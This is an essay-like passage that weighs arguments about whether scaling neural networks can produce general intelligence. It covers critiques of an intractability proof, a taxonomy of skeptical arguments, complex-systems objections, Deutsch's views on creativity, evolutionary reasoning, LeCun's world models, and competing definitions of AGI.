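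If the proof were sound, it would also show that learning easier tasks is intractable. Nothing in it depends on the behaviour being human, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout and conclude that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, is intractable. Yet a neural network learned to classify them well in 2012. A defender could reply that the task is intractable and the engineers were lucky, so Guerzhoy adds a task that is certainly easy, sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same substitution would "prove" that this is intractable too.

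The mistake is familiar in complexity theory. The problem SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. SAT is NP-complete, so probably no fast method solves every case. But if each clause of the formula has only two variables, a fast method exists. The hardness of SAT in general therefore doesn't show that a particular formula is hard, and a proof that human behaviour is hard to learn must likewise use facts about human behaviour.

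The closest thing to a reply from van Rooij seems to be a point from social media that Guerzhoy cites and answers. The point is that the distribution in the proof isn't completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample from it quickly. This requirement excludes too little, because a computer can quickly produce garbled strings that no person would utter, and a distribution of such strings would still meet it.

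Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that because Ingenia works under ideal conditions, the theorem sets a lower bound on the difficulty, and real engineers with messy data must face a harder problem. This would be a good argument if the idealisation made the problem easier in every respect. Perfect data do make it easier, but having to handle any distribution makes it much harder, and no one has shown which effect is larger.

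The theorem's low bar, which is to do better than random choice, creates a further difficulty. A language model's reply to a question in English is usually acceptable, while a random string of letters almost never is. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless hold that existing systems fail to meet even this minimal standard, and they cite studies in which apparent human-likeness disappeared under stricter testing. Such studies can show that models differ from people, but not that models do no better than random choice. Models would have to do that badly if the theorem applied to human behaviour and existing systems were as poor as the paper claims.

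### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy thinks that a better proof of this kind would face serious barriers, but doesn't claim that every such proof must fail. It would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. It would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, but some methods are far better for a particular problem. Convolutional networks, the kind that succeeded on ImageNet, suit photographs partly because they detect the same small patterns everywhere in an image. A proof that learning human behaviour is infeasible would have to show that no practical method has a suitable bias. It is possible that nobody will ever find such a method, but Guerzhoy knows of no proof of that.

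One way around these difficulties might be to find a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can follow very complicated algorithms, so perhaps the data contain functions as hard as those in the puzzle. Guerzhoy doubts this for two reasons. First, people have little working memory and run long algorithms on paper. Including the written steps in the data makes the algorithm easier to learn, while leaving them out may make the task unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key. Second, people may mostly follow known algorithms rather than arbitrary ones, and a learner could find the known ones in the training data as computer code.

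Van Rooij and colleagues do establish that learning can't succeed through computation alone, whatever the data are like. It needs data with the right structure and a method that suits them. They are also right that no one has proved AGI to be inevitable. Guerzhoy agrees, and says the critique doesn't prove the opposite of their claim. But van Rooij and colleagues also require anyone who calls AGI inevitable to prove that a tractable procedure exists and that they have it. That standard may suit the word "inevitable", but it is much too strict for someone who says only that scaling will probably work, and who could be right without being able to prove anything about the procedure in advance.

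The barriers also affect how much the lack of an impossibility proof should count in favour of scaling. This depends on $s$, the chance that researchers would have found a proof by now if scaling can't work. If nobody can define human-like behaviour precisely enough to prove theorems about it, $s$ is small. The failure of the proof that Guerzhoy criticises is therefore only weak evidence for scaling, because proofs of this kind would probably fail even if their conclusion were true.

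### Five kinds of limit

The Ingenia theorem is unusual because it is precise enough to refute. Most arguments that language models have permanent limits are informal, and it is often unclear what limit the writer means. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, translates these arguments into the terms of the theory of computation and finds five kinds.

| Kind of limit | What the argument asserts |
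|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No program could produce human-level language, however long it ran |
| Intractable | A program could do it, but not in a feasible time |
| Unlearnable | A feasible program exists, but language models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data |
| Unrepresentable | No setting of a language model's parameters would produce human-level language |
| Category error | Producing human-level language isn't a computation in the first place |

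The physicist Roger Penrose argued for the strongest of these limits, uncomputability. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose held that mathematicians aren't bound in this way. *Paradigms for computation* quotes his conclusion that they "are not using a knowably sound calculation procedure". The argument depends heavily on the word "knowably", because mathematicians could still be thinking by a computation that nobody can show to be free of error, and this seems plausible. Guerzhoy notes that the argument can also amount to a charge of category error, because Penrose suggests that the brain may compute in some way that no ordinary computer can.

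The philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor made a more cautious argument based on the frame problem, which is roughly the problem of working out which of one's beliefs a new event affects. The problem is intractable in general, but people don't solve it perfectly either, so Guerzhoy classes Fodor's argument as one that human-level language *may* be intractable.

In a 2023 *New York Times* essay, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors made several kinds of argument against ChatGPT. They wrote that true intelligence is capable of moral thinking, which Guerzhoy reads as a charge of category error. They also predicted that such programs might misunderstand "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to people. This looks like a claim about what models can represent, and anyone can test it by asking one. They also contrasted ChatGPT with young children, who learn language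 from very little data. This argument is closest to a claim about learnability.

The linguist Emily Bender has also made several kinds of argument. A 2021 paper by Bender and three co-authors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Guerzhoy takes to compare language models with n-gram models, an older technique that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words. An n-gram model can't add two arbitrary integers, because with long enough numbers some of the digits it needs fall outside its window. The argument works against large networks only to the extent that they resemble n-gram models. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller had charged their opponents with a category error, arguing that a system trained only on the form of language can't in principle learn meaning. They also predicted that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals", which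 GPT-2 had failed to do. GPT-3, a much larger model that appeared the same year, could do simple arithmetic.

Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of arguments are about learnability, even when their authors seem to have something stronger in mind. Claims about learnability are the easiest to compare with experience, which makes the dispute easier to resolve. But they are hard to prove, because whether a method can learn something from a feasible amount of data depends on the method and the data, and there are few proofs about either.

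The taxonomy also separates arguments that human-level language *cannot* be computable or tractable from arguments that it *may* not be. A "cannot" claim covers every possible program, so no list of failures can establish it, as Bender and Koller's prediction illustrates. It needs a proof. A "may not" claim is a conjecture. Its author should give some reason to take the possibility seriously but doesn't need a proof, since the claim is compatible with eventual success. For the same reason, it can't support a prediction that machines will never succeed.

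Guerzhoy doesn't expect proofs from the optimists either. Guerzhoy thinks that if a human-level language system is ever demonstrated, this will more likely happen before anyone proves such a system is possible than after. If that's right, $t$ (the chance that researchers would already have a theory of success if scaling works) is also small, and the lack of a proof on either side shouldn't change anyone's view much.

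### P versus NP and the origin of language

Arguments from intractability usually also assume that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but no one has proved it. If they were the same, problems that look intractable, including Perfect-vs-Chance, would be tractable.

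Guerzhoy thinks the assumption that P ≠ NP may beg the question. Suppose that the Earth is a physical system, that physical processes on it produced organisms with human language, and that producing such organisms is computationally intractable if P ≠ NP. Then either P = NP, or something exponentially unlikely happened here. A person can consistently believe the latter, since the universe may be so large that the event had to happen somewhere, and anyone wondering about it would have to live on a planet where it happened. But Guerzhoy would rather doubt that P ≠ NP, an unpopular position that some experts hold, than believe that something so unlikely happened.

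A less dramatic way out, which also seems the most natural, is to give up the premise that producing language users is intractable. Intractability is a property of a whole class of cases, and the origin of language on Earth was only one case. Solving one large SAT formula wouldn't show that P = NP, only that this formula was easier than the worst ones. The origin of language may be similar, which makes it poor evidence about P and NP but a fair objection to anyone who says that computational complexity rules out human-level language in a physical system. It has little bearing on learnability, since evolution didn't train on samples of human behaviour.

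### Complex systems and a losing gamble

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue for impossibility without using complexity theory at all. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the thesis of a book they first published in 2022, that no machine will ever achieve AGI. Their argument has four steps:

1. A computer can only execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
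2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. Therefore no computer program can reproduce the behaviour that makes up human intelligence.

They define a complex system as one whose parts depend on one another and whose behaviour changes with context. It constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, and the set of states it can be in isn't fixed. The mathematical core of their argument is that such systems are non-ergodic.

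A process is ergodic if the average over a long time in one case equals the average over many cases at a single time. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05$$

so the average wealth of a huge crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a single player who keeps going will win about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss together multiply their wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$. The typical factor per round is therefore

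$$\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$$

which is a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have an average of about $13,150, while the typical player has about 52 cents. A few enormous fortunes account for the difference. Someone who knew only the crowd's average would give each player very bad advice.

Landgrebe and Smith see a similar danger for machine learning. The usual mathematical guarantee that a trained network will do well on new cases holds only if those cases come from the same distribution as its training examples. They argue that human life keeps producing situations from new distributions, so the guarantee never applies.

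The gamble itself undermines this argument, because it is non-ergodic yet very easy to model. The two calculations above model it completely. The chances in each round never change, so a program that watched a few hundred rounds could learn both factors and their odds, and then work out that the typical player goes broke. Non-ergodicity therefore doesn't prevent modelling, and it isn't the same as a change of distribution. Landgrebe and Smith partly anticipate this objection by warning that the simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they say lack recurrent patterns. But then their conclusion depends on the lack of patterns rather than on non-ergodicity, and human behaviour has many recurrent patterns. They themselves accept that language models have captured most of syntax.

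The lack of a guarantee that a program will succeed also doesn't prove that it will fail. People constantly face situations unlike any in their past, and no theorem guarantees that they will cope. Landgrebe and Smith even define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. As strict materialists, they believe that a physical system does this, and they would still need to show that no program can.

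Landgrebe and Smith's position yields the prediction that machines will be unable to cope with sequences absent from their training material. They support it with evidence that some well-known tests are unreliable. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, as well as signs that several models had seen some of the solutions in training. Landgrebe and Smith concede that such flaws weaken the evidence for general intelligence but are not evidence that it is impossible. Leaked answers also can't explain how AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics, because those problems had no known answers.

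### What networks can represent and computers can simulate

Landgrebe and Smith discuss two theoretical arguments on the other side. One is that neural networks are universal approximators, as George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. Take a network with a single hidden layer, which computes

$$g(x) = C\,\sigma(Ax + b)$$

where $x$ is a list of input numbers, $A$, $b$ and $C$ contain the parameters, and $\sigma$ is a fixed continuous function that isn't a polynomial, applied to each number separately. For any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded region, and any error that someone is willing to tolerate, some network of this form stays within that error of $f$ everywhere in the region.

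The universal approximation theorem rules out the broadest claims that networks can't represent what intelligence requires. If intelligent behaviour is a continuous function from inputs to outputs, some network can approximate it as closely as desired. But the theorem guarantees only that such a network exists, not that its size is practical or that training will find the right parameters. Landgrebe and Smith stress this point, and accept that the capacity to represent functions isn't the bottleneck. They add that the theorem applies to a fixed function on a fixed region, while people act in a world that keeps changing. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a function can take a person's whole history so far as its input, so a person who changes with experience is still following one fixed function. The history must have a maximum length, and it does because human lives are finite.

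The other argument is from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system, an idea now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. The computer has to be a quantum one, because Deutsch showed that a classical computer couldn't perfectly simulate every such system. The brain is a physical system, so if the principle is true, a computer could in theory simulate it.

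Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They add that using it would require the equations and exact starting state of a brain with roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, and of its surroundings, which nobody can measure. They also argue that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path through life and wouldn't help anyone predict an open environment.

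They are right that the principle is unproven and offers no practical way to build anything. Their point about a single path is much less convincing. A machine that simulated one person's brain exactly, and received the same kind of input from the world, would be as intelligent as that person. Neither the machine nor the person could predict the future of an open environment. If true, the principle therefore supports the claim that some machine could be generally intelligent. It doesn't support the claims about learning, scaling or dates, because a simulation built from the laws of physics needn't learn anything from data.

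### Whether a machine must model the whole brain

Most of the dispute with Landgrebe and Smith is about their assumption that a machine could be generally intelligent only by reproducing the system that makes people intelligent. They defend it by pointing out that a partial malfunction of that system, as in neurological and psychiatric illness or intoxication, is enough to impair the mind. This shows that a human brain needs its parts, but a different kind of machine might not need the same ones, just as an electric car doesn't need the spark plugs that a petrol engine does.

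The computer scientist William Rapaport made the general objection in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), a review of Landgrebe and Smith's book. He distinguishes simulating a behaviour from emulating it. A machine simulates a person's behaviour if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, by whatever means. It emulates the behaviour if it also goes through the same steps, perhaps down to fine internal details. For example, two programs can sort a list correctly by completely different methods. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can emulate the human neurocognitive system, and they may well be right. But most AI researchers would be content with simulation, and it would not have to match any one person exactly. People's abilities vary widely, so a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range.

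Landgrebe and Smith reply in their book that even an approximate model of a complex system is bound to fail, because its results deviate exponentially from reality. That is a good reason to doubt that a model could predict what a particular person will say next month, but a poor reason to doubt that it could say something sensible. A small error in today's measurements ruins a weather forecast for a day two months ahead, yet the simulated weather for that day can still be realistic, with plausible winds and rain. Similarly, general intelligence requires sensible behaviour, which doesn't have to match an actual person's in every detail.

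Rapaport also doubts that completeness would be desirable. Every model leaves things out, and people act on partial models of the world because a complete one would have too much detail to use. Landgrebe and Smith write that machines with inadequate models will misread a cry for help or miss a pun. People sometimes make these mistakes too. Landgrebe and Smith similarly demand that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, while a more ordinary standard would be that they cause fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

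The book uses "cannot" in two senses, much as the Ingenia proof uses $\mathcal{D}$ in two senses. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean a mathematical impossibility, and they compare it with the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. His proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction, so it covers every program that anyone could write. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book. The book instead offers a detailed account of why "existing" mathematics and "known" kinds of model fall short, along with the opinion of eminent physicists that no sufficiently radical new mathematics will appear. This supports the claim that nobody knows how to model complex systems completely, which is much weaker than the claim that nobody could.

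Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder can be long enough. Rapaport also wrote in 2023 that language models only appear to reason, plan and understand, and suggested combining neural networks with hand-written programs for common sense. On that view, scaling would only lengthen the ladder, and a person can reject the impossibility claim while still expecting larger networks to fall short.

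## Whether building intelligence requires understanding it

People who have no proof that scaling must fail can still argue from what nobody understands:

1. General intelligence depends on some principle.
2. Nobody knows that principle.
3. Nobody builds a thing of this kind without knowing the principle it depends on.
4. Therefore scaling will not produce general intelligence.

The argument doesn't rule out intelligent machines. If it is correct, more computation wouldn't help, because scaling keeps the method much the same and so adds nothing to what engineers know. The argument still applies if intelligence depends on many separate tricks rather than one principle, since nobody has a full list of the tricks either. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether people can build an intelligent machine without understanding intelligence.

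### Deutsch on creativity

David Deutsch has made the best-known version of the argument. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argued that AGI must be physically possible but that the field had made no progress in six decades. He has compared expecting AGI without first understanding how it works to expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if they are built tall enough.

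Deutsch argues that the field lacks a theory of creativity, the ability to create new explanations. He relies on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people arrive at theories by guessing rather than by deriving them from observations, and then use criticism and evidence to eliminate the guesses that fail. For example, Deutsch had seen thousands of days in years beginning with 19, but he wasn't surprised when a year began with 20, because he had an explanation of how calendars work. He concludes that trying to build a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas rests on a false view of knowledge, and compares it to treating infectious disease by balancing the bodily humours.

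Deutsch's 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* applied this to training. Chess programs improved because programmers confined them ever more narrowly to moves likely to reach a fixed goal. A thinking player could choose to lose, or invent a new game. Its goals are ideas that it creates and revises, so nobody can specify its correct outputs in advance. Deutsch therefore expects that programmers will have to give up training programs to meet testable objectives. If he is right, the scaling hypothesis is false, and so are most versions of the claim that learning from data could produce AGI.

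The calendar example is weaker than it looks, because a learner that had seen only dates beginning with 19 would probably get the year 2000 wrong, but one that had also seen how people count would not. The step from Popper to training objectives is also doubtful, because an objective determines what training rewards but not everything the trained system can do.

Deutsch argues that the human brain evolved because it helped people copy their elders' culture faithfully. He rejects the idea that the benefits of innovation drove its evolution, since hardly anyone innovated for hundreds of thousands of years. To copy a complex behaviour, people had to guess what each part of it was for, which took creativity. On this account, selection for imitation produced creative minds. Pretraining likewise rewards a network for imitating what people write. The network might still find a shallower way to imitate,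 like the "aping" that Deutsch attributes to animals, but his history of the brain gives no reason to think that a narrow objective can't lead to creativity. He also considers evolving an AGI in a virtual environment, and objects to the experiment on moral grounds without calling it impossible.

Deutsch also argues that the missing theory may be "just a single idea", because humans have creativity, apes don't, and their DNA differs very little. This doesn't follow, because the difference may be only the last of many parts, most of which chimpanzees already have. It may also be largely a difference of size, since a small genetic change can make a brain grow larger, and human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees. That would fit the scaling hypothesis. Deutsch rejects this explanation, and in *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel, he guessed that an ape's brain could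 run a human mind if someone could transfer the program.

In the same interview, Patel asked about a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program, so it needs no creativity. Someone could explain away almost anything a language model does in the same way, by crediting its training data. But Deutsch has accepted a test that would make this difficult. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future GPT-8 that solves quantum gravity and explains why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. No training data contain a solution to quantum gravity, because nobody has one. Models have already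 solved open problems in mathematics, but people gave them most of those problems, and Deutsch puts great weight on choosing one's own. If a trained network did pass his test, he would have to accept that training can produce an AGI before anyone has a theory of creativity.

### Evolution as a counterexample

Natural selection produced human minds without understanding anything. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers inferred from this that engineers can probably produce human-level AI too, and fairly soon. Moravec made a comparison with birds, bats and insects, which showed that flight was possible long before people managed it.

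*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two arguments from evolution. The first is that evolution, a blind process, found a design for intelligence, so the problem can't be extremely difficult and engineers should be able to solve it. This assumes that engineers search at least roughly as well as evolution does, which needs its own evidence. The second is that engineers could rerun evolution on a computer.

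Shulman and Bostrom estimated the cost of a rerun. They put the number of neurons alive at any time at about $10^{25}$, of which insects have about a tenth, and allowed a billion years of evolution. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To fit the billion years into one year of computing, a machine would need

$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times 10^{3} = 10^{37}$$

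operations per second. Depending on how much detail a neuron needs, their estimates run from $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$, while the fastest supercomputer of 2012 managed $10^{16}$. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Natural selection spent a lot of its effort on things like immune systems, and kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom said the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and found no good way to tell.

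These figures provide little evidence about how much computation scaling would require. Mutations are random, whereas training a neural network involves calculating how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Training also starts from text in which people have already written down much of what they know.

Both arguments face a deeper problem, an observation selection effect. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe that it did. Even if intelligence were so hard to evolve that it appeared on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life, any intelligent beings would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if it evolved almost everywhere. If the observation is certain either way, its likelihood ratio is 1, and it shouldn't change anyone's opinion of how hard intelligence is to evolve.

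Whether that reasoning is right depends on an unsettled question about what people may infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain it with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. Someone then discovers that they are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, they should reason as if they were a random pick from everyone who exists. The chance of such a low room number is 100% after heads and 1% after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that a person's existence is evidence that many people exist. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before the person learns the room number, and equally likely afterward.

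The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where it does contains vastly more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to answering a biological question with almost no biological evidence. Without the assumption, the selection effect remains, and the argument that intelligence evolves easily needs evidence that wouldn't be found on every planet where observers evolved.

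Animal intelligence provides some evidence about how likely evolution was to produce intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since developed memory and tool use separately from human ancestors. Intelligent observers would find that their own ancestors became intelligent however unlikely that was, but this doesn't explain why octopuses did too. The evolution of memory and tool use was therefore probably not an unlikely accident. The evidence doesn't cover the origin of nervous systems, which all these animals inherited, or the gap between crow and human intelligence.

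The timing of evolution also helps. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If evolution needs $n$ hard steps in a row and completes them within a habitable period $T$, the probability that it has finished by an earlier time $t$ is

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{n}$$

The Earth will probably stay habitable for another 1.1 billion years, so about four fifths of its habitable period had passed when people appeared. If evolving intelligent life takes seven hard steps, about 21% of the planets that manage it would do so this early ($0.8^7$). If it takes 100, only about one in five billion would. So there were probably few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

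They conclude that the evolutionary argument should raise confidence in human-level AI somewhat, because the record rules out many, though not all, of the ways intelligence could have been exceedingly hard to evolve. Evolution more clearly refutes the claim that intelligence can't arise without understanding, since it produced intelligence without any, even if that took great luck. A defender can still claim that people, with the resources available to them, can't build intelligence without understanding it. Evolution doesn't refute this narrower claim, but what people have built is relevant to it.

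### Inventions before and after their theories

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first general analysis of heat engines. Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, decades before scientists established that germs cause disease. Jenner's vaccine counts against Deutsch's comparison with bodily humours, because it worked against an infectious disease long before the correct theory existed. Both men did have some relevant knowledge. Newcomen knew that condensing steam leaves a partial vacuum, and Jenner knew that people who had caught cowpox seemed to escape smallpox.

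Two layers of carbon, each one atom thick, can become a superconductor when one is rotated 1.1 degrees relative to the other. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with Google's James Manyika, the computer scientist Yann LeCun calls this behaviour extremely difficult to explain.

By contrast, the theory behind the atomic bomb came before the bomb itself. By 1940 physicists had calculated that a modest amount of uranium-235 could sustain an explosive chain reaction. The United States then built enormous plants to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium before anyone had seen such an explosion. It is hard to imagine people arriving at the bomb by trial and error.

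These cases differ in whether partial success is visible. A slightly better steam engine pumps slightly more water, so an engineer can keep improving it without a theory. A lump of uranium just below the critical mass doesn't explode at all. Deutsch's skyscrapers resemble the uranium, since a taller one is no closer to flying. Neural networks look more like the steam engine, because larger ones have generally been more capable and developers can measure the improvement.

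Steady improvement can still stop short of the goal. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have argued convincingly about whether chemical rockets would get there, because nobody knew how the energy of chemical reactions compares with the Earth's gravity. Brooks thinks AI is now in a similar position, so no one can estimate how hard the task is. He is nevertheless sure that the present route will not succeed, and likens it to trying to reach the Moon "on winged aircraft".

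The two statements are compatible. In 1820, an educated person could have ruled out wings as a way to reach space without being able to judge rockets, because wings need air and air thins with height. But that conclusion relies on a definite fact about wings. To justify his confidence, Brooks needs a similar fact about present AI methods, and not knowing what intelligence is doesn't provide one.

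### Networks that nobody can fully explain

People have built language models without understanding much about how they work. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside networks, writes on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* page that "nobody really knows how they work internally". For years the team mainly aimed to explain a network's mechanisms completely, by breaking the network into understandable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has now turned mostly to research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

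The models' abilities grew in the meantime. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers do have some insight into how the models work. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading out concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. The tool is useful, but it is far from explaining how a model proves a theorem.

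The premise that people can't build what they don't understand has turned out to be false for many abilities. Engineers built networks that translate and write software, though nobody could have stated the principle by which a network does either. LeCun, who had worked for years on predicting video, was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text.

Deutsch could answer that none of these abilities is general intelligence. According to Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch made the point in a talk that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. This reply protects the premise but removes its historical support, because if general intelligence is unlike everything else engineers have made, examples of other inventions can't show that it requires a theory. The premise would then need an independent argument, such as the one from Popper.

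"Knowing the principle" is also ambiguous, because it can mean knowing how to produce something or knowing how it works. Long before anyone knew about genes, farmers improved their crops by sowing seed from the best plants. Engineers likewise know how training changes a network, though they can't fully explain the result. Sutton's advice to build in only the means of discovery amounts to a bet that knowing how to produce intelligence is enough, while the argument from ignorance depends on the assumption that it isn't.

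### LeCun's case for world models

A more specific argument names the thing that is missing:

1. General intelligence needs X.
2. Scaled-up networks lack X.
3. More scaling will not supply X.

LeCun thinks X is mainly a world model. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but thinks this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs. The AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen similarly holds that several algorithmic ideas are missing. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun left Meta after 12 years and raised a reported $1 billion to build world models at a new company, AMI.

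A world model takes the present state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the state that would follow:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

A system with a world model can choose a goal and search for a series of actions that would reach it, even in a new situation. LeCun objects that a pure language model produces one token after another without searching. Developers improve it by training it on good answers, but people can ask endlessly many questions, and the model may fail badly on an unusual one.

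LeCun also thinks that next-token prediction won't carry over to the physical world. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited. But even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has $2^{10000}$ possible versions, or about $10^{3010}$, and many details of a real scene, such as the movement of each leaf, are unpredictable. His alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One part of the network turns the input into a more abstract description that leaves out what can't be predicted, and another part predicts the next description. The gas law, $PV = nRT$, similarly predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. The main difficulty is that the network can make perfect predictions by giving every input the same description, which is useless because it contains no information about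 the input.

LeCun's evidence includes driving. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report on his talk in Seoul, he accepted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics. But he said that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere.

The claim that intelligence needs a world model is plausible, at least if the model can be rough, because a planner has to foresee what its actions will do. It could do some of this in words, though, as when someone reasons that a stack of boxes will fall if they pull out the bottom one. Language leaves out most unpredictable detail, as LeCun wants an abstract description to do. But it leaves out too much to guide a hand or a steering wheel, so his argument is stronger for robots than for office work or mathematics.

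It is harder to show that present networks lack world models. Their designs have no component with that label, but training could have produced something that does the same job. Researchers would have to explain the network's mechanisms to be sure, and they can't yet do so fully. Poor driving is some evidence that a system's world model is bad, but it doesn't show that the system has none. LeCun concedes that some systems now search by generating many candidate answers and selecting the best, though he calls this very primitive and no longer counts these systems as pure language models.

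The claim that more scaling won't help is the least secure. LeCun gives a good reason to doubt that a network could learn physics by predicting every pixel, but predicting pixels is only one way to scale. If a company trained a JEPA network on an enormous amount of video and it worked, strict scaling of language models would have failed, but someone using the broad definition might still call it a success for scaling. LeCun was also surprised that this kind of learning succeeded first with language, because he had expected it to succeed mainly with video. Since he was wrong about what prediction could teach a network, he might also be wrong about its limits.

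The argument works only if all three claims are true. Someone who gives the first a probability of 80%, and each later one 80% if those before it are true, should give the conclusion only about 51% from this argument alone. That is still substantial, and a world model isn't the only candidate for X. Patel thinks present models lack basic learning abilities, and Deutsch thinks they lack creativity. A person can reasonably believe that something is probably missing without being confident about any particular ingredient.

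Nobody understands intelligence, but skeptics of scaling can't conclude from this alone that a world model is essential, or that training could never produce one. The less anyone knows about what intelligence requires, the less reason there is to believe either claim. In the 2012 essay that the Oxford Martin School abridged, Deutsch wrote that no brain on Earth was close to knowing what brains do to achieve their abilities. If so, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure that a large network will never do the same. Optimists also have to know what intelligence needs before they can say that prediction and practice on enough data will supply all of it.

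## How an unsettled definition of general intelligence moves the burden

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. That depends largely on what "AGI" means. If Astra does qualify, scaling in the broad sense has already produced AGI, and supporters of scaling have met any burden of proof they had.

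### One system under five definitions

OpenAI trained Astra in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 graphics chips, and designed it to work inside ordinary software. In a demonstration it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court.

The oldest definition depends only on conversation. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing whether people exchanging written messages with a machine can tell it from a person. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that judges in a 2025 test identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Astra is a much later and stronger model, so it would presumably pass too.

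A second definition is based on breadth, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Whether a system qualifies then depends on which human it is compared with. Astra does very well against an ordinary adult, who can't write software or improve a theorem about prime numbers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management professor Ethan Mollick (2026) sets a higher bar: an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. In November he judged that Claude Fable 5.2, released two months after Astra, was "almost" there, so Astra probably falls short too.

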